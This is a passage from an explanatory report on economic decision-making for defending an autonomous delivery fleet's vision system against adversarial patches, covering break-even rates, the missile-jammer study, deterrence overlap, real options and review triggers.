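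A budget that lists losses for the current system but none after the redesign understates the cost of redesign. In the example, this omission lowers the break-even rate to 45 encounters a year. At 50 encounters a year, redesign would look $0.49 million cheaper than hardening but actually cost $0.51 million more.

The 1% success rate is optimistic because it assumes that attacks fool the camera and the lidar independently. For shapes that fool both, the rate calculated earlier is 8%, which is higher than the 5% for hardening, so redesign is never cheaper.

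Thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars show how much loss can remain after a defensive measure. By December 2024, almost two years after the companies began their software update, theft claims for eligible cars had fallen by about 70% from their peak, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute. There were still 10 to 11 claims a year per 1,000 insured cars, compared with fewer than three for all makes. The figures for eligible cars include those without the update. In Saint Paul, the two makes accounted for 22% of stolen vehicles in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2020, according to the Minnesota Attorney General.

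**Ignoring lost service.** A workshop's quote covers parts and labour, but the operator also loses $100 for each day a vehicle is off the road. If the work takes one day, leaving out that loss lowers the calculated break-even rate to 50. If the vehicles wait in a queue and each loses five days, the true rate is 81.

Needless braking can also reduce service after the retrofit. If each vehicle loses one minute a day this way, the fleet loses 25,000 hours a year, worth about $310,000, and the break-even rate rises to 72. This cost won't appear on an invoice, so the operator has to measure it in a trial.

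**Comparing different time spans.** Kneifel and Webb say every option must be compared over the same period. If an operator compares a three-year retraining contract with five years of lidar at 60 encounters a year, hardening appears to cost $5.14 million and redesign $7.40 million, although redesign is cheaper when both are measured over five years. Spreading the lidars' cost over the ten years they could last, when the vehicles carrying them will be scrapped in five, makes redesign look cheaper than it is and lowers the apparent break-even rate to 31 encounters a year. If the operator can sell the used lidars, it should subtract their discounted resale value instead.

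The operator should also account for any difference in when the two options take effect. The example assumes that every vehicle has its lidar from the first day, but the workshops would need about a year to fit them all, and on average half the fleet would be unprotected during that year. Hardening has no such delay. At 40 encounters, the delay adds $0.83 million to the cost of redesign, for a total of $7.83 million, and raises the break-even rate to 76.

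**Ranking by payback or return.** At 60 encounters a year, redesign leaves the operator $0.29 million better off over five years than hardening does, but hardening ranks higher on both payback and return. After subtracting upkeep, hardening recovers its up-front cost in five months and redesign in just over two years. Hardening also saves $9.60 for every dollar invested up front, compared with $1.90 for redesign. Payback excludes the savings that come after the investment has paid for itself. Kneifel and Webb recommend ratios of savings to investment for ranking separate projects when money is short, but warn against using them to choose between alternatives for the same project.

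A security team undervalues redesign if it pays for the whole lidar but counts only the attacks it prevents. A lidar also helps a vehicle detect parked cars at night and in glare. If it prevents ordinary crashes worth $0.4 million a year, or $80 per vehicle, the break-even rate falls from 56 encounters to 36, and redesign becomes the cheapest option at 40. If the other benefits exceed about $0.79 million a year, hardening is never the cheapest option.

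A team that wants its project approved can easily exaggerate such benefits. The operator can check them by fitting lidars to a few hundred vehicles and recording how often the lidar detects an obstacle that the camera misses. Crashes alone would be too rare to provide a useful estimate within a year.

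## Deciding when the attack rate is unknown

The delivery operator's lidar redesign is cheaper than hardening above 56 encounters a year, but the operator has no good incident records for estimating its encounter rate. It can still use break-even analysis, which here means judging whether the true rate is plausibly above 56.

The threshold is easier to judge when it is expressed as a number of patched cars. If each patched parked car causes ten encounters, like each altered stop sign in the earlier example, the threshold of 56 encounters a year is equivalent to about six patched cars a year. A depot manager with no opinion about attack rates may well have one about whether somebody is patching a car every two months. If everyone the operator asks thinks the number is far below six, they don't need to agree on the exact number.

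An operator who can't revisit the choice minimises expected cost by comparing the threshold with the probability-weighted average attack rate, not the most likely rate. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 10 encounters a year and a 10% chance of an organised campaign that causes 600. The average is 69, so redesign has the lower expected cost, even though there is a 90% chance that it will prove unnecessary.

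### Missiles and airliners

The University of Southern California's Center for Risk and Economic Analysis of Terrorism Events (CREATE) used break-even analysis on a much larger problem of the same kind. The US government was considering whether to put infrared jammers on airliners to confuse the guidance of shoulder-fired heat-seeking missiles. Attacks were rare, nobody knew their probability, and every aircraft would need expensive equipment.

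In *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?*, von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan (2006) built a decision tree, which sets out the events that could follow each choice, with their probabilities and costs. These were the main inputs, for a period of ten years:

| Input | Base value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists attempt an attack | 50% | 0–100% |
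| The missile hits, without a jammer | 80% | 50–100% |
| The plane crashes after a hit | 25% | 0–50% |
| Share of attempts that jammers deter | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of hits that jammers prevent | 80% | 50–100% |
| Economic loss after a crash | $100 billion | $0–500 billion |
| Cost of the jammers | $10 billion | $5–50 billion |

The economic loss is so large because people fly less after an attack. Even a miss causes 10% of that loss, and a hit followed by a safe landing causes 25%. The 200 deaths and the lost plane add only $1.2 billion to the cost of a crash.

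With these values, an attempted attack costs $37.2 billion on average without jammers and $15.4 billion with them. Jammers also halve the number of attempts, but they cost $11 billion whether or not anyone attacks, including $1 billion for false alarms. If p is the probability of an attempt without jammers, the expected costs in billions of dollars are

without jammers: 37.2 × p

with jammers: 11 + 15.4 × p ÷ 2.

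The two are equal when p is about 37%. At the base value of 50%, jammers are the better choice, at $15 billion against $19 billion. With the other inputs at their base values, jammers are also worthwhile if the economic loss exceeds $74.3 billion or the jammers cost less than $13.8 billion.

Opponents of jammers objected strongly to the researchers' base result, and supporters objected to results that went the other way. The researchers eventually stopped presenting a single base case and showed how the answer changed with the inputs. For example, with a 25% chance of an attempt and a $50 billion loss, the expected cost is $12.0 billion with jammers and $4.7 billion without.

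The base cost of $10 billion is low, which favors buying the jammers. Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan cite a RAND estimate of $10 billion to buy them and $2.5 billion a year to run them, or $35 billion over ten years. At that cost and a $100 billion loss, the break-even probability in the equations above is over 100%, so jammers would not be justified even if an attack were certain. At a 50% chance of an attempt, the loss would have to exceed about $245 billion to justify them.

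The dispute over the jammers' price therefore mattered at least as much as the dispute over the probability of attack, and was easier to settle. The researchers doubted that more work would improve the probability estimate, and recommended getting firmer figures for the jammers' cost and the economic loss. The delivery operator should likewise get a firm quote for fitting lidars before it pays for a study of who might attack it.

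### Splitting the benefit

Nobody had measured how many attacks jammers would deter, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that they deter 50%. If they deter none, the break-even probability rises from 37% to about 50%, which removes the advantage jammers had in the base case.

Later work from the same centre separates three benefits of a defence: deterrence, which makes an attack less likely; lower vulnerability, which makes an attack less likely to succeed; and smaller consequences if it does. In *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence*, John, Dillon and colleagues (2022) illustrate these benefits with invented figures for sniffer dogs at an airport. The expected yearly loss is $44.3 million without dogs and $8.6 million with them, a benefit of $35.7 million before subtracting the cost of the dogs.

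Changing only the probabilities of attack, to isolate deterrence, gives a benefit of $28.2 million. Changing only the chance of catching an attacker gives $25.5 million. The dogs don't affect the consequences of an attack in this example, so these are the only two parts, but they add up to $53.7 million, $18 million more than the total benefit. The two parts overlap because the dogs can't catch an attacker they have already deterred. An operator that estimates the benefits separately and adds them up will overvalue its defence. CREATE reports that the team has since applied the split to missile defences, in *Partitioning the Expected Value of Countermeasures with an Application to Terrorism*.

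The overlap is large for the delivery operator too. If lidars discouraged half of all attempts, the break-even rate would fall only from 56 encounters to 50, because the lidars would have defeated most of those attempts anyway. Since deterrence is the hardest benefit to estimate, the operator can calculate the break-even rate without it, then check whether adding it changes the decision.

Attackers who give up one method may also turn to another. Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan expected jammers to make attacks with laser-guided missiles and rocket-propelled grenades more likely, and thought this shift was by far the most important subject for further research. If patches no longer work on delivery vehicles, an attacker can still put traffic cones in front of the vehicles.

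### The value of waiting

The operator can often postpone an expensive measure until it knows more, rather than choosing once as assumed so far. Economists call this a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later. The option has value when the investor can't get the money back and expects to learn something useful by waiting. However, the operator bears any losses from attacks during the delay.

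Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn applied this "wait-and-see" reasoning to information security in 2003. Böhme and Moore summarise it in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010) as underinvesting at first and then reacting to attacks. Their model adds an attacker who looks for the easiest way in.

In each round, the defender decides which of 25 threats to protect against, and the attacker then uses the cheapest one still open, provided the attack is profitable. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only estimate what each attack costs the attacker. The cheapest attack has an expected cost of $15,000, the next $16,000 and so on, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. If the attacker gains as much as the defender loses, and the estimates are exact, the defender should block the 11 attacks that cost $25,000 or less. In the results below, σ measures how far the true costs can differ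 from the estimates:

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chance to invest** | | | | |
| Defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
| **Can add defences later** | | | | |
| Defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
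| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

Being able to add defences later can reduce or increase a defender's initial spending, depending on the level of uncertainty. When uncertainty is moderate, a defender who can add defences later buys fewer at the start and suffers more attacks, but gets a better return because the attacks show where to spend. When uncertainty is high, a defender who must choose all defences at the start buys none, while one who can add more later still finds it worthwhile to start with seven.

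British banks saw their weakest link change after they replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected, but fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the physical card much faster than the banks had predicted. Many banks then began issuing card readers that check PINs for online payments.

Whether this approach suits an operator depends partly on how easily it can move its budget. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) found that reacting can do as well as the best advance plan if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can observe past attacks and move its budget between defences without penalty. The delivery operator can move engineers from work on patches to work on posters within a week, but it can't turn 5,000 installed lidars back into cash. That makes hardening easier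 to add after an attack and gives the operator a reason to delay buying the lidars until it knows more. But Böhme and Moore also find that large up-front costs can justify more protection at the start when uncertainty is moderate, so the argument for waiting doesn't apply to every expensive measure.

The operator can act to reduce uncertainty rather than wait for information. *Real Options Models for Proactive Uncertainty-Reducing Mitigations and Applications in Cybersecurity Investment Decision Making* criticises classic models for leaving out measures that themselves reduce uncertainty, such as a small trial. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to security work at the design stage, through which the defender learns more about the weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive.

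### Two possible rates

Suppose the delivery operator faces either 10 or 100 encounters a year. Both are equally likely, and it learns which is true after one year. All other figures are those of the invented example with $1,000 lidars, and a redesign takes effect at once. The five-year costs, in millions of dollars at today's value, are:

| Plan | 10 a year | 100 a year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
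| Redesign now | 6.40 | 8.19 | 7.30 |
| Harden throughout | 2.70 | 11.68 | 7.19 |
| Accept the risk for a year, then choose | 2.00 | 11.71 | 6.85 |
| Harden for a year, then choose | 2.54 | 10.18 | 6.36 |
| Know the rate at the start | 2.00 | 8.19 | 5.10 |

The cheapest plan available is to harden for a year and then choose. Hardening costs $0.5 million up front. At 100 encounters, the first year's upkeep and losses come to $2.8 million, worth $2.593 million today. The operator then pays $5 million for the lidars and $0.8 million a year for four years. Those payments are worth $7.65 million at the end of the first year, or $7.083 million today, which brings the plan's total to $10.18 million.

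If the attack rate turns out to be 10, the first year costs $0.55 million, which is worth $0.509 million today. The operator then stops the upkeep and accepts the risk, because further hardening would cost more than it saves. The next four years of losses, at $0.5 million a year, are worth $1.533 million today, which brings the total to $2.54 million. The average of the two cases is $6.36 million.

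If the operator must commit for five years, its best choice is to harden throughout, at an average cost of $7.19 million. Knowing the attack rate at the start would cut that average to $5.10 million, a saving of $2.09 million. Learning the rate after a year would save $0.83 million, so the operator should pay no more than that for the monitoring that makes the later choice possible.

Hardening for a year is the best plan if the probability of the high attack rate is anywhere between about 26% and 66%. Below that range, the operator should accept the risk for the first year, and above it, redesign immediately. If the operator had to choose permanently between hardening and redesign, redesign would be better above about 52%. Being able to reconsider after a year raises that threshold to about 66%.

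### When waiting is wrong

Waiting is harder to justify when attacks can kill. At 100 encounters a year, five attacks succeed in the first year against the hardened vehicles, compared with one if the operator redesigns at once. If one success in 50 kills somebody, waiting carries about an 8% chance of a death that redesign would have prevented. The operator's estimate may include only its own share of that harm, and no later decision can reverse a death. Waiting is also harder to justify when an accident could permanently end the operator's permit, because the operator would have no business left in which to use what it had learned.

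A long lead time can make information about the attack rate useless by the time it arrives. Suppose the redesign protects no vehicle until a year after the operator orders it, perhaps because the new software needs a year of testing. At 100 encounters, ordering it now and hardening in the meantime would cost $10.55 million, less than the $11.68 million for hardening throughout. Ordering it a year later would cost $11.89 million, which is more than hardening throughout. The average cost of hardening for a year and then choosing rises to $7.11 million, and learning the rate saves only $0.08 million. The operator could use the year to write and test the software without buying the lidars, which would be worth up to $0.75 million if it removed the delay.

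Last year's rate is also a poor guide when an attack can spread quickly, as the Hyundai and Kia thefts did. An operator that counts ten encounters, drops its defences and then faces 100 the following year loses $5 million, as much as the lidars would have cost. An operator should revisit its estimate when attack code or printable patterns are published, even if its own logs haven't changed.

The operator also learns nothing by waiting if it doesn't notice the attacks. At ten encounters per patched car, the high rate means ten patched cars a year. If the operator discovers only one in ten on average, it has about a 37% chance of finding none that year and could easily conclude that the rate is low.

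Waiting may not be best for other people, even when it is best for the operator. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own costs and say that public policy may have to correct for the harm to others.

### Triggers written in advance

A plan to reconsider later should include a date and specify which events would reopen the decision, who checks for them and what evidence counts. Otherwise, the operator may just keep paying for hardening.

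The most direct trigger is the logged encounter rate. The level should rise as the vehicles age. Once the operator has paid hardening's up-front cost, redesign is cheaper above these rates:

| Years of service left | Encounters per year | Patched cars per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 6 |
| 4 | 75 | 8 |
| 3 | 97 | 10 |
| 2 | 140 | 14 |

Counting crashes isn't enough to log encounters, so staff can also review recordings when one vehicle detects a parked car and the next vehicle on that street doesn't. A trial of lidars on 250 vehicles would also reveal patched cars that the cameras miss, and would cost $250,000 plus the logging software. If those vehicles are spread evenly over the routes, together they will pass about 40% of the patched cars. They would find about four a year at the high rate and usually none at the low one.

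Another trigger for redesign is a second beaten defence within a set period, such as 18 months. One failure may be bad luck, but two suggest that hardening loses effectiveness faster than budgeted. The operator needs to define "beaten" in advance, then run track tests at fixed intervals with adaptive and newly published attacks. With 60 encounters a year and four years of service left, redesign becomes cheaper once attacks on the hardened detector succeed more than about 6% of the time, instead of the assumed 5%. Telling those two rates apart would take around 3,000 test approaches. The operator might therefore count a defence as beaten when the success rate returns to the unhardened detector's 10%, which is much easier to detect.

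Upkeep needs a separate limit. At 40 encounters a year and with five years left, the earlier limit of $0.63 million a year rises to $0.75 million if the operator has already paid the up-front cost of hardening. To check upkeep against this limit, the operator needs complete accounts, including the hours engineers spend repeating old attacks and investigating false alarms, though the forecast for the remaining years matters more than last year's bill.

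The decision should be reviewed for each new vehicle generation, even if nothing else has changed. Factory fitting lowers the break-even rate to about 15 encounters a year, so evidence too weak to justify a retrofit may be strong enough to justify factory fitting in the next model. The review has to take place before engineers finalize the design, and it needs test results for objects made to fool both camera and lidar.

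Many firms probably couldn't check most of these triggers today. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about defending machine-learning models. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release or considered doing so, and none reported monitoring a model for attacks in service. The interviewees were few, came from a freelancing platform and mostly worked on things like sales forecasts, so carmakers may do better.

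The reasons are mostly organisational. Employers rarely required staff to learn about adversarial attacks, and most of the available material was research papers. It was often unclear who was responsible for defending a model, and the machine-learning and security teams hardly talked to each other. Mink and colleagues also found a lack of resources and product-ready defences.

In a delivery company with the same problems, the security team might receive reports of patched cars while the perception team decides on retraining, and neither would know the encounter rate. Giving one person the job of checking the triggers, with a budget for track tests and access to the vehicles' recordings, would solve much of this. Otherwise, the operator will probably keep hardening for all five years, at an average cost of $7.19 million instead of $6.36 million.
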